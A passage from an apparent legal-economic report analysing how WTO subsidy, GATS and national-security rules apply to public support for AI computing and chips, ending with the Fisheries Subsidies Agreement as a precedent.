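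An earlier plan shows how small the difference can be in practice. Under the terms in EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, written before the call, bidders could choose between an upfront contribution to their equipment and guaranteed purchases of computing time, typically over five years. The public side would receive a share of the capacity either way, and the two payments would be worth the same after accounting for the cost of capital. If that cost is 8 percent, €200 million upfront is equivalent to about €50 million a year for five years. The upfront payment is clearly a financial contribution, while the EU could argue that the yearly payments are not. That argument would be weaker if a company took the option of being paid in advance for computing time, since the payment would look more like a loan.

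Even if the purchases count as a financial contribution, they confer a benefit only if the public buyers pay more than the market price. A WTO panel could compare what they pay with the prices in the long contracts that private companies already sign for computing. Ontario's wind power had no separate market price to use for such a comparison.

### India's GPU hours

India pays part of the price when start-ups and researchers rent GPUs from private companies. After three rounds of bidding, these companies' winning bids averaged about ₹115 an hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Users pay an average of ₹65, according to India's Press Information Bureau. The government normally covers 40 percent of the cost, but it covers the full cost for companies that train foundation models, which are large general models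 that others use to build products (Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*).

Demand for the scheme's GPUs has been weak. By August 2026 the government had approved 9.318 million GPU hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). That is enough to run about 1,060 GPUs for a year, and the scheme has more than 38,000. In the latest round, for 10,000 more GPUs, the government will therefore buy five years of computing time itself and pass it on to users. Officials also told Business Standard that providers may sell spare capacity abroad at higher, commercial rates.

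The discount is a financial contribution to the user, and its value is easy to calculate. It is harder to show a benefit to the companies that own the GPUs, because they won their contracts by offering the lowest price. But a guaranteed buyer for five years lowers their risk, and an official said the guarantee would help them attract investors.

India's 2026–27 budget proposed that foreign cloud companies pay no Indian tax until 2047 on income from serving overseas customers from Indian data centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty*. A tax exemption for income from exporting goods is a standard example of a prohibited export subsidy, but no WTO rule bans export subsidies for services. India could also argue that the exemption does not depend on exports, because sales to Indian users can qualify if they go through an Indian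 reseller, according to India Briefing's *Budget 2026 Explainer*.

### American tax exemptions, land and loans

In the US, states provide the largest government support specific to data centres. Most exempt servers and other data-centre equipment from sales tax, usually if the owner invests a minimum amount. Virginia gave up $1.6 billion this way in fiscal 2025, about 16 times its early projections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks*. Georgia expects to lose $2.5 billion in fiscal 2026 (AutoInformed's *Data Center Tax Abatements Threaten State Budgets and You*). These costs have turned some states against the exemptions, and by September 2026 more than ten had paused or cancelled them (McGeever, 2026, *States Increasingly Pulling Rug Out From Under Big Tech*).

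A tax exemption is a financial contribution only if the government gives up revenue "otherwise due". In *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, a paper for an American taxpayers' group, Walczak argues that states give up no such revenue when they exempt servers from sales tax. In his view, the tax should fall on what consumers buy, not on the equipment companies use to produce it. Since 46 states either exempt manufacturing machinery automatically or have no sales tax, on this view exempting a server treats it the same way as a metalworking machine.

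The economic argument is good, but a WTO panel would look at how each state's own tax rules work. Only two states exempt all data centres automatically. Elsewhere, a small data centre can pay the tax while a large one does not, which suggests that the exemption is a departure from the normal rule. Walczak replies that legislators copied this incentive format from one another, and that it makes normal tax treatment look like a special benefit.

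Governments also offer land and cheap finance. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four federal sites for AI data centres, and that November it lent $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy. Both kinds of support are financial contributions. But the loan went to the power company, so to treat it as support for Microsoft, a complainant would have to show that it lowered the price Microsoft pays.

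### Vouchers and a national computing plan in China

Chinese cities issue computing vouchers that cover part of companies' costs for renting computing power. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of them in July 2025. A voucher works like India's discount, and whether it is specific depends on who can use it. China is also planning a $295 billion national network of data centres that would run mostly on Chinese chips, according to *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026).

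| Support | Financial contribution? | Benefit | Specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free time on EU supercomputers | Yes | The market price of the time | Probably not |
| EU purchases from gigafactories | Disputed | Any overpayment | Yes |
| Indian GPU discounts | Yes | The discount | Probably, if only AI projects qualify |
| Chinese computing vouchers | Yes | The value of the voucher | Depends on who can use them |
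| US state tax exemptions | Disputed | The tax saved | Yes |
| Public land, loans and guarantees | Yes | The saving compared with market terms | Depends on who qualifies |

Even if every answer is yes, a complainant would usually still have to prove harm to its trade in goods, unless the support favours domestic chips. The SCM Agreement does not count lost sales of services, such as when a foreign cloud company loses customers to a subsidised data centre.

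### The Chinese power discount

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting the electricity bills of large data centres by up to half. TechRadar's *China offers Alibaba and other domestic giants half-price data center energy* says that only sites using Chinese processors qualify, and investingLive's *China offers big power subsidies to boost local AI chips* (2025) says that sites still using Nvidia's advanced chips do not. The beneficiaries included ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which had complained of higher bills after switching to Chinese chips. Those chips are 30 to 50 percent less energy-efficient than Nvidia's H20, according to Wccftech's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the Power Efficiency*.

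The discount is about large enough to cancel that disadvantage. A chip that is 50 percent less efficient needs twice the electricity for the same work, so at half price its electricity bill matches that of the more efficient chip at full price. A chip that is 30 percent less efficient needs about 1.43 times as much electricity, so its bill is 29 percent lower.

If the reports are accurate, the discount is probably a prohibited subsidy because it requires the data centre to use local chips. The ban on local-content conditions applies even though the data centre sells a service, because the chips are goods.

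A complainant would first have to establish who bears the cost. If a province pays part of the electricity bill, that is a direct transfer of money. If a grid company or power producer charges less, the complainant must show that the company is a public body or that the government entrusted or directed it to cut the price.

A data centre that uses 500 million kilowatt-hours a year at a market price of 0.40 yuan per kilowatt-hour would pay 200 million yuan, so a 50 percent discount would give it a benefit of 100 million yuan. China could not reduce that figure by arguing that its chips are inefficient, because the market price of electricity does not depend on how efficiently the customer uses it.

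China would have a better argument if the market price were low. The provinces have more wind and solar power than they can easily use, and Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) suggests that Beijing wants data centres to absorb the surplus. If large data centres in a province pay 0.30 yuan, or 0.20 with Chinese chips, the first cut, from 0.40 to 0.30, may reflect the surplus, and only the second depends on the chips.

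The best evidence would therefore be electricity bills from two similar data centres in the same province, one with Chinese chips and one with imported chips. A complainant would also want:

- the provincial notice or instruction that sets the condition;
- budget or company records showing who paid for the discount;
- an application that officials refused because the site used imported chips;
- the definition of a "domestic" chip.

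The outcome of the case could depend on which chips count as domestic. A processor that Huawei designs in Shenzhen but has made in Taiwan is an import when it reaches China. If such a chip qualifies, the condition favours Chinese companies but not necessarily Chinese goods, and a complainant would have to show that in practice recipients can meet the condition only with chips made in China.

None of this evidence is public, and the story rests on unnamed sources. Reuters could not immediately confirm it, according to a copy of its report on LexisNexis, *China offers tech giants cheap power to boost domestic AI chips*. Press reports may be enough to request consultations, since the SCM Agreement requires only a statement of the available evidence at that stage, but they would not be enough to win the case. If China then refused to hand over documents, the panel could draw adverse conclusions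 from the refusal, as the Appellate Body confirmed in the 1999 dispute over Canadian aircraft.

A careful complainant would also allege a breach of GATT Article III:4. That claim succeeded against Ontario without proof of a benefit. China could not defend the discount as a payment to domestic producers, because the money goes to companies that buy chips.

The EU sets a milder condition for its gigafactories. Operators may buy hardware from suppliers in Europe or in "likeminded countries". An operator could therefore use only American chips and still qualify, which makes it difficult to call the condition a preference for domestic goods. But GATT Article I generally forbids a member to treat one country's goods better than another's, and China could complain that the condition excludes its chips while allowing American ones. The exemption for government purchases might not protect the EU because,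 as with Ontario's electricity, the public buyer is purchasing computing time but discriminating over the chips that produce it. The EU would probably have to rely on the security exception.

### When is a power line general infrastructure?

The panel in the Airbus dispute held that infrastructure is "general", and so outside the definition of a financial contribution, only if it is available to all or nearly all users. Availability depends on access in practice as well as in law. Under this test, neither the wetland that Hamburg turned into an industrial site for Airbus nor the airport runway that Bremen lengthened for the company's use was general infrastructure.

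By that standard, reinforcing a public grid is general infrastructure if other customers can use the extra capacity, even if a new data centre prompted the work. A line that runs only from a power station to a data centre is not general infrastructure, and several projects in China are closer to this type. *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (王, 2026) describes a solar farm in the Ningxia region that supplies data centres directly, and Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* describes industrial parks with their own renewable power and storage. Even so, a data centre that pays the full market price for a dedicated line receives no subsidy.

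Public supercomputers are harder to classify. Supporters compare them to roads, and EuroHPC's machines are open to researchers, public bodies and companies in many countries. Unlike most roads, however, they require users to apply for large blocks of computing time, officials decide who gets them, and an hour used by one start-up is unavailable to another. A small trial allocation open to almost anyone who asks can reasonably be considered general infrastructure, but an award of 50,000 GPU hours to a selected company looks more like an ordinary service provided free of charge.

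### What the GATS does about subsidies

In Article XV of the GATS, members recognise that subsidies can distort trade in services, but they commit only to negotiating rules. The talks began in the 1990s and have not produced any. A member harmed by another's subsidy may ask for consultations, and the subsidising member must give the request "sympathetic consideration". The GATS has no ban on export or local-content subsidies, no procedure for proving serious prejudice and no countervailing duties.

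Two general obligations in the GATS fill part of the gap. Most-favoured-nation treatment, which applies to nearly all services, forbids a member to favour one foreign country's suppliers over another's. National treatment forbids a member to favour its own suppliers over foreign ones, but only in the sectors it lists in its schedule of commitments and subject to any limits it sets there. A subsidy that only domestic companies can get may therefore break the GATS, but a subsidy of any size complies if it is open to foreign-owned companies on equal terms.

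The schedules mostly date from the 1990s and use an older United Nations list of services. The list includes "time-sharing", in which a customer buys computer time, but not cloud computing. In a 2009 dispute over Chinese limits on foreign publications and music, the Appellate Body ruled that a commitment on distributing sound recordings also covered online distribution. A panel would therefore probably find that a commitment on time-sharing covers rented GPUs.

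The EU has promised national treatment for data processing, but its schedule lets it reserve subsidies for companies established in the EU, and it has made no commitment on research subsidies. It could exclude a cloud company with no European operation from the gigafactory scheme. Excluding the European subsidiary of an American company solely because of its American owner would be harder to justify. The GATS exempts government purchases for public purposes from national treatment, and the EU could argue that it is buying computing for such purposes. However, the exemption does not cover services bought for use in supplying commercial services, and start-ups will use some of the computing time to supply them.

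When China joined the WTO, it made an unusually broad promise on computer time-sharing services. Its schedule exempts existing subsidies in audiovisual, aviation and medical services, but not in computing. In principle, a voucher that companies could spend only with Chinese-owned providers would therefore be open to challenge. But China regulates cloud computing as a telecommunications service, for which it promised foreign companies much less, so a complainant would first have to show that cloud computing counts as time-sharing.

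India promised the least of the three. In its original schedule, it made no commitment on computer services supplied from abroad and promised national treatment only to foreign companies that set up in India, with foreign ownership of up to 51 percent. A data centre in Singapore therefore has no claim to India's GPU subsidy. It would probably have none even if India had made a full commitment, because under the WTO's scheduling guidelines a member need not extend its measures to suppliers outside its territory.

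The WTO's own work on AI has not filled this gap. The WTO Secretariat's *World Trade Report 2025*, which covers AI and trade, estimates that AI could raise the value of trade by more than a third by 2040. It also counts almost 500 quantitative restrictions on AI-related goods in 2024, up from 130 in 2012. The report gives subsidies much less attention than tariffs and quantitative restrictions, and a Secretariat report cannot bind members.

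### Following one GPU hour

In July 2025, an Indian start-up could rent an Nvidia H100 to train a model at a subsidised price of ₹92 an hour, and the lowest bid for this chip was around ₹140, according to The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. On those figures, the government pays about ₹48 an hour.

| Stage | What is sold | Which rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chip enters India | A good | The GATT and the full SCM Agreement |
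| The data centre buys servers and power | Goods | The ban on local-content subsidies, if support depends on the choice of goods |
| The start-up rents the GPU hour | A service | The GATS, which does not limit the ₹48 itself |
| A customer abroad uses the model online | A service | The GATS |
| A customer abroad downloads the model | Disputed | The GATT or the GATS |
| A carmaker exports cars that run the model | A good | The SCM Agreement again, if the benefit reaches the carmaker |

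The SCM Agreement applies again at the last stage because it covers services that a government provides cheaply to a producer of goods. If the carmaker rents the subsidised hours itself, it receives the benefit directly. If it buys the finished model from the start-up at a market price, the start-up may have kept the whole benefit, and an investigator would have to prove that some of it reached the carmaker.

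The subsidies are also small relative to the value of the cars. Countervailing duties on a developing country's goods require subsidies above 2 percent of the goods' value. A carmaker with sales of ₹10 billion would have to receive more than ₹200 million in subsidies to pass that threshold, or about 4.2 million GPU hours at ₹48 each. By August 2026, India had approved little more than twice that amount for all its projects.

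### Is a downloaded model a good or a service?

WTO members have argued since 1998 about whether a product delivered entirely online is a good or a service. Software on a disc is a good, and an AI model shipped on a hard drive presumably is too. The US has tended to favour the GATT's stronger protection for digital products, while the EU has treated electronic deliveries as services.

A downloaded model is arguably a good because it does the same job as the copy on the drive. The customer can store it, run it without further help from the developer and, if the licence allows, pass it on. One objection is that customs schedules classify physical objects, and the disc or drive is what crosses the border. Another is that the customer usually gets a licence to use the model, not ownership of it. Using a model through the developer's website or programming interface is clearly a service, because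 the developer runs the computers and the customer never holds a copy. Members could still disagree about which service it is. For example, answering legal questions with a model might count as data processing or legal advice.

Whether an AI model counts as a good or a service matters most for models that companies release for anyone to download. A rival developer's government could argue that a subsidy for such a model had caused lost sales or depressed prices, but only if the model counts as a good.

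A countervailing duty would be of little use even if the model were a good. For most of the time since 1998, WTO members have agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. Many of these models are also free to download, so a duty set as a percentage of the price would be zero. An authority could try to charge a fixed duty per copy instead, but the first customer to download the model could copy it within the country, leaving no further imports to tax.

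## Chip export controls and the national security exception

Governments can also protect a lead in chips with export controls, which require companies to get a licence before they sell certain chips, machines or chemicals abroad. South Korea and China have each complained to the WTO about such controls, but neither case produced a ruling, so they did not settle how far national security excuses a breach of trade rules. Governments now cite security to justify chip subsidies as well, but the SCM Agreement has no security exception of its own.

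### Korea's complaint against Japan

In 2019 Japan tightened export controls on photoresists, high-purity hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimides, which Korean companies use to make chips and displays. The Korea Times (2023) describes this as apparent retaliation for a Korean court ruling that Japanese companies must compensate victims of wartime forced labour.

Korea filed a WTO complaint against Japan in September 2019 (DS590). It objected that Japanese exporters could no longer use a single bulk licence for shipments to Korea, although Japan had put no similar restriction on sales to other members. The WTO set up a panel in July 2020. Korea argued that the controls caused needless delays and raised costs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea-Japan Engage in Full-Scale Legal Battle Over Export Controls at WTO*. Jaffe (2026) notes in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement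 on Tariffs and Trade* that Japan never answered the complaint in writing.

The two governments settled in March 2023. Japan eased the controls, with METI citing improvements in Korea's own export control system, and Korea withdrew the complaint. By then, according to research that Jaffe cites, the controls had drastically cut trade in the affected chemicals between Japan and Korea, while both countries traded more with the US.

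### China's complaint against the US

In October 2022 the US restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. The rules also cover some products that companies in other countries make with American technology. China requested consultations that December (DS615). It made two main claims under the GATT:

- Article I requires equal treatment of all members, and the US applies stricter licensing rules to exports bound for China.
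- Article XI forbids most restrictions on exports other than duties and taxes, and the US usually refuses licences for the Chinese companies on its restricted list.

China added claims about services, investment and patents. It said that the US controls about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international arrangements, and that the controls' real aim is to preserve an American lead in technology. The US agreed to talk but replied that the WTO cannot review national security issues. The US let Taiwan join the talks after Taiwan cited its 26 percent share of global chip revenue, according to USTR (2023).

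Jaffe calls it a "surprisingly close call" whether the controls break the GATT, because no panel has applied Article I to security controls. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American export licences, and GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1 on security grounds without examining Article I. A breach of Article XI seems less doubtful. The US, the EU and Japan won a case under that article against China's export quotas on rare earths in 2014, and a licence that officials normally refuse restricts exports at least as much as a quota.

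China has updated its complaint several times, most recently in January 2025, but the case has not gone to a panel. A win would have little effect while the US can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. China also has its own export controls to protect. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, and a strict ruling on the national security exception could have counted against that ban.

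Negotiations have achieved more than the complaint. In late 2025 the US suspended for one year a rule extending its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies, and China eased some of its controls on minerals. In January 2026 the US opened the way for some chip sales to China (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China While Privileging Domestic*, 2026). China is still dissatisfied, and in June its commerce ministry accused the US of abusing export controls in the name of security (Xinhua, *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply*, 2026).

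### What Article XXI says

If DS615 reached a panel, the US would rely on GATT Article XXI, which has three paragraphs. Paragraph (a) lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Paragraph (c) covers action a government takes to meet its peace and security obligations under the United Nations Charter, such as enforcing sanctions.

Most disputes are about paragraph (b). It allows any action that a member "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action falls into one of three groups:

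- (i) it relates to nuclear materials;
- (ii) it relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment";
- (iii) the member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The difficult question is how much of the exception the word "considers" covers. A panel first answered this question in April 2019, in a dispute over Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan (DS512). Russia argued that it alone could decide whether the exception applied, but the panel ruled that the member decides part of this and the panel decides the rest.

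| Question | Who decides | What a panel checks |
|---|---|---|
| Does the action fall into group (i), (ii) or (iii)? | The panel | The facts |
| What are the member's essential security interests? | The member | Good faith |
| Is the action necessary to protect them? | The member | Whether it is a plausible way to do so |

Russia still won, because the panel found that Russia's conflict with Ukraine was an emergency in international relations and that the transit limits were a plausible response. The panel also said that a government must explain its security interests in more detail the further the situation is from armed conflict.

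The plausibility test is easy to pass, but a measure can fail it. In 2020 a panel considered Saudi Arabia's treatment of a Qatari television network under the equivalent security exception in the WTO's intellectual property agreement. Saudi Arabia had cut ties with Qatar, and the panel accepted that this was an emergency. It excused measures that kept the network from hiring Saudi lawyers, because they limited contact with Qataris, but it did not excuse Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute a pirate broadcaster, because the refusal had no plausible connection with protecting Saudis from terrorism.

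### The 2022 rulings against the US

In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the US's use of the national security exception in two sets of cases. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had challenged tariffs on steel and aluminium, and Hong Kong had challenged a rule that its goods carry the label "China". The US defended the tariffs by arguing that excess production abroad threatened industries its security depends on. It defended the labelling rule by citing China's suppression of rights and freedoms in Hong Kong.

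Both defences failed on group (iii). The marking panel said that an emergency must be of the utmost gravity and amount to "a breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations, and that the situation in Hong Kong did not meet that standard. The steel panel held that general concerns about military supply and critical infrastructure did not amount to an emergency either. The American tariff on advanced chips has the same basis in US law as the steel tariffs, so it would probably fail for the same reason. The US appealed both panel rulings to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeals.

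The export controls on chips are more likely to qualify under group (ii). Jaffe draws on a test by the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, which considers how likely the product is to reach a military, how sensitive it is, and whether military tension exists. A chip built to military specifications easily meets this test. The case for an ordinary commercial processor is less clear, but the Chinese military has reportedly bought Nvidia chips despite the ban, and Jaffe thinks this would probably be enough to meet the test.

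That conclusion is fairly generous to the US, because a few diverted chips do not show that a shopping website's order for 10,000 processors serves a military purpose. The US has also weakened its case by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for 25 percent of the proceeds (LexBlog 2026). The US could answer that officials still check each buyer, but a panel might ask why a payment to the US government makes a dangerous sale safer.

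### The American position

The US argues that "considers" covers all of paragraph (b), so that each government decides for itself even whether an emergency exists. In its fullest recent statement of this view, *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (March 2026), the US asks WTO members to adopt a binding interpretation under which a panel could only note that a government had invoked the exception. It reasons that security is a political matter, and that litigation is futile because no government will give up a measure it thinks its security requires.

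The prediction about governments is realistic, but it does not establish what the text means. If a government could declare an emergency whenever it wished, the three groups would exclude nothing. Davies, in *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, also argues that the text does not support the American reading. That reading would protect other governments equally. China could defend its mineral bans just by invoking security, and the US could not ask a panel to review that claim.

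An earlier American proposal, from December 2024, was to let a country injured by a security measure bring a "non-violation" complaint, in which a member asks for compensation for lost trade without having to prove that the other government broke a rule. That seems a sensible compromise, since the measure could stay in place and the injured country could still seek compensation. The March text does not mention the idea, and IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) raises the question of whether the Trump administration still supports it.

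Three-quarters of WTO members would have to approve a binding interpretation, and they have not done so. In *WTO General Council Meeting*, Barloon (2026) expressed American disappointment that the March ministerial conference had failed to deliver key outcomes. A further meeting in October ended without decisions on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

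### Does the exception cover subsidies?

Under Article XXI of the GATT, nothing in "this Agreement", meaning the GATT, prevents a member from protecting its security. A government can therefore invoke the exception against a claim under GATT Article III:4, for example over a rule that favours domestic chips. The Appellate Body never decided whether the exception can also excuse a breach of the SCM Agreement, and the question remains unsettled.

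Lawyers have mostly debated whether the GATT's exceptions apply to the SCM Agreement in connection with Article XX, the list of general exceptions, but much of the reasoning carries over to the security exception in Article XXI. IELP Blog's *GATT Article XX, Environmental Measures, and the SCM Agreement* (2011) quotes a paper by Ingrid Jegou and Luca Rubini, who argue that the Article XX exceptions do apply. They reason that the SCM Agreement builds on the GATT's own articles on subsidies and countervailing duties, that countries accept the WTO agreements as one package, and that nothing in the SCM Agreement rules the exceptions out. Another argument is that Article XXI can excuse a complete ban on trade with an enemy, so it would be strange if it could not excuse a grant that does far less damage to trade.

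The opposing argument compares the SCM Agreement with other WTO agreements. The TRIMs Agreement expressly incorporates the GATT's exceptions, and the agreements on services and intellectual property have their own security clauses. The SCM Agreement has neither, although the same negotiators completed all four agreements together. Even its lapsed Article 8 protected no subsidies on security grounds. IELP Blog's *More on GATT Article XX and Non-GATT Agreements* (2010), in discussing these arguments, notes that the ban on export and local-content subsidies opens with a single express exception, for the Agreement on Agriculture.

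The Appellate Body's rulings on China's terms of entry to the WTO also favour the narrower reading. In 2009 it let China invoke a GATT exception because the promise at issue referred to China's right to regulate trade consistently with WTO rules. In 2012 it refused to let China invoke one for a promise on export duties that contained no such wording.

The text therefore supports the view that Article XXI does not apply to the SCM Agreement. The American proposal would not clearly change this, because it calls for members to interpret the security clauses in the agreements on goods, services and intellectual property and does not mention subsidies. However, it would stop panels from reviewing the exception in "any dispute" where a government invokes it, and the US could argue that this includes subsidy disputes.

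### A secure military chip line

Suppose Northland, the invented country from the earlier examples, pays a company $1 billion to run a guarded production line that makes chips only for its missiles and radar. Northland would need the national security exception only if the payment harmed another member's trade. Such harm is unlikely, because the chips never reach the commercial market and Northland's army would not have bought foreign ones.

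If Northland also requires the line to use domestic wafers, so that no foreign supplier can tamper with them, it breaks GATT Article III:4. Article XXI should excuse that breach, because the chips supply a military establishment and preventing sabotage is a plausible reason for the rule. But the wafer condition also makes the payment a prohibited subsidy, and on the narrower reading, Article XXI does not apply to the SCM Agreement, so nothing excuses the subsidy. This is the best case for reading Article XXI into the SCM Agreement, because few governments would accept a ruling that a country must open its missile programme to foreign wafers. Northland could probably avoid the problem by buying the wafers itself, under the GATT's exemption for government purchases, and supplying them to the line.

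The national security defence is weaker if a subsidised chipmaker also sells to carmakers. The subsidy could then harm trade, as the Pentagon's research funding for Boeing did.

### A commercial plant justified by supply risk

Northland's $2 billion grant for a memory-chip plant is the most common kind of chip subsidy. Ministers say that a war over Taiwan could cut off chip supplies. If Eastland proves that the plant has taken sales from Eastland's companies, Northland will want to invoke the national security exception.

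Northland would probably lose even if Article XXI applied to subsidies. Memory for phones and laptops does not supply a military, so group (ii) would cover at most the share that Northland's armed forces need. Group (iii) requires an emergency at the time of the action, not just a fear of one. After the steel ruling, a general wish to keep an important industry at home is not enough either.

If Taiwan were blockaded, Northland could point to a real emergency, and a grant for new chip capacity would be a plausible response even if the plant took four years to build. Northland might not need the national security defence, however, because Eastland would struggle to prove lost sales during a shortage.

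### A national AI training cluster

Now suppose Northland spends $3 billion on computing time from a private cluster of 100,000 AI processors. Its defence ministry uses 10 percent of the hours, and start-ups and universities use the rest. Like the EU's gigafactory purchases, this spending may fall outside the SCM Agreement, so Northland may not need the national security exception.

That changes if Northland requires the cluster to use processors made in Northland. The condition violates GATT Article III:4, and if the payment counts as a subsidy, the condition makes it a prohibited one. Northland could defend the condition under group (ii) for the roughly 10,000 processors that do military work. For the others, it might argue that a model trained by a start-up could later help the army. Czechoslovakia objected to this kind of reasoning in 1949, warning that "practically everything may be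 a possible element of war potential". A panel that accepted the argument for the whole cluster would struggle to reject it for a university or a power station. Northland would do better to put the defence ministry's processors in a separate building under a separate contract, and apply the condition only there.

Export controls give some governments a stronger reason for such a condition. China can argue that it needs data centres with Chinese chips because the US may cut off foreign chips at any time. This argument would easily make the condition plausible, but China would still have to prove an emergency. Its trade truce with the US suggests that relations have not broken down.

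The EU may need the exception too, because its hardware rule for AI gigafactories could breach GATT Article I by shutting out Chinese chips. Article XXI certainly applies to a claim under the GATT, and the EU could cite Russia's war in Ukraine as the emergency. It would then have to explain how excluding Chinese processors from a European data centre helps protect Europe from that war.

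## How the Fisheries Subsidies Agreement bans subsidies

Under the SCM Agreement, most subsidies are lawful until another member proves that they harm its trade. The WTO's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies bans some subsidies because they deplete fish stocks, whether or not they distort trade. That makes it the closest WTO precedent for a ban on subsidies that speed up an AI race. Members adopted it in June 2022, and it took effect on 15 September 2025. The WTO describes it as the organisation's first agreement to focus on the environment (*Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies*).

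About 35.5 percent of the world's fish stocks were overfished in 2021, up from 10 percent in 1974, according to *The WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies* (2026), a factsheet from SADSTIA, a South African trawling association. *The costs of subsidies and externalities of economic activities driving nature decline* cites an estimate that governments paid $35.4 billion in fishing subsidies in 2018, 63 percent of which increased the capacity to catch fish.

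WTO members began negotiating over fisheries subsidies in 2001. At their 2005 ministerial conference, they called for a ban on subsidies that contribute to excess capacity and overfishing, according to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies*. They could not agree on that ban in 2022, so they adopted narrower rules and kept negotiating the rest.

### Why a subsidy can leave fewer fish

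Economists explain the damage with a model of an open-access fishery, which any boat may enter. Let c be the cost of a day's fishing, p the price of a tonne of fish, q the share of the stock that one boat catches in a day, and S the size of the stock. A day's catch is qS tonnes and sells for pqS. While that is more than c, fishing is profitable and more boats enter, which reduces the stock and everyone's daily catch. Boats stop entering when pqS = c, so the stock settles at:

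S = c/(pq)

Suppose a day's fishing costs $1,000, fish sell for $2,000 a tonne, and a boat catches a hundred-thousandth of the stock each day. The stock settles at 50,000 tonnes. If the government pays 20 percent of the cost, a day costs the owner $800, and boats keep entering until the stock falls by 20 percent, to 40,000 tonnes. A 25 percent supplement to the price of fish would have the same effect.

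The effect on the yearly catch depends on how fast the fish breed. Suppose the stock would level off at 100,000 tonnes without fishing, and a stock of S tonnes grows by 0.4 × S × (1 − S/100,000) tonnes a year. In the long run, the yearly catch equals that growth.

| | No subsidy | 20% subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Fish stock | 50,000 tonnes | 40,000 tonnes |
| Days fished each year | 20,000 | 24,000 |
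| Yearly catch | 10,000 tonnes | 9,600 tonnes |
| Value of the catch | $20.0 million | $19.2 million |
| Full cost of fishing | $20.0 million | $24.0 million |
| Paid by taxpayers | Nothing | $4.8 million |

With the subsidy, boats spend 20 percent more days at sea and catch 4 percent less fish. Their owners end up no richer, because new boats enter until the extra profit is gone. An unsubsidised foreign boat fishing the same stock now earns $800 a day against costs of $1,000, so it has to leave. This happens even if the subsidised fleet sells all its fish at home and never competes with anyone's exports.

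A subsidy can increase the catch. If a day's fishing cost $1,600, a subsidy would lower the level at which the stock settles from 80,000 tonnes to 64,000 and raise the yearly catch from 6,400 tonnes to about 9,200. The model also assumes that nobody limits fishing. If a government enforces a catch limit, a fuel subsidy mostly raises boat owners' profits and has little effect on the stock, although it gives the owners more reason to lobby for a higher limit. The OECD's *Government support for fisheries should be redirected* (2025) makes the same qualification when it finds that 65 percent of support in 41 economies risks encouraging overfishing where management is ineffective.

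### Which subsidies the agreement covers

The Fisheries Subsidies Agreement, published in the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol amending the Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (2023), uses the SCM Agreement's definitions, so a complainant must still prove a financial contribution, a benefit and specificity. A fuel tax exemption open to every industry will therefore usually fall outside the agreement, no matter how much of the fuel goes to fishing boats. The agreement also excludes fish farming, inland fishing, and payments from one government to another for the right to fish in the recipient's waters.

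A footnote makes each government responsible for the subsidies it pays, regardless of the boat's flag or the owner's nationality. For fishing, this largely settles which government is responsible for cross-border subsidies, a question members are still disputing in the Indonesian steel case.

The agreement bans subsidies based on who receives them, which fish the recipients catch and where, rather than listing forbidden kinds of subsidy. A grant for a new engine, for example, can be lawful or unlawful depending on these factors.

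| Ban | Trigger | Who makes the finding | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing (Article 3) | A final finding against a vessel or its operator | The coastal country, the vessel's flag country or a regional fisheries body | Developing countries, in their own waters, until September 2027 |
| Overfished stocks (Article 4) | Official recognition that the stock is overfished | The coastal country or a regional fisheries body | Measures to rebuild the stock; the same delay for developing countries |
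| Unregulated high seas (Article 5) | Fishing outside national waters and outside any relevant regional body's control | No finding needed | Disaster relief |

Regional fisheries bodies are organisations through which countries jointly manage fish in a stretch of ocean. A country's own waters, its exclusive economic zone, normally extend up to 200 nautical miles from the coast.

### Illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing

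Suppose Eastland's coastguard catches a Northland trawler fishing without a licence in Eastland's waters, and Northland subsidises the trawler's fuel. Eastland must tell Northland that it has detained the vessel or opened an investigation, give it a chance to exchange information, and tell it the final decision and any penalty. Northland must then stop the subsidy for at least as long as the penalty lasts. If a regional body has put the trawler on its list of offenders, Northland must also keep the subsidy stopped until the trawler comes off the list.

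Northland cannot retry the case. It can object that Eastland skipped one of these steps or lacked relevant facts, but otherwise Eastland's finding determines whether Northland may pay the subsidy. This is unusual in subsidy law, and it works because the country whose fish the trawler took often has the best evidence.

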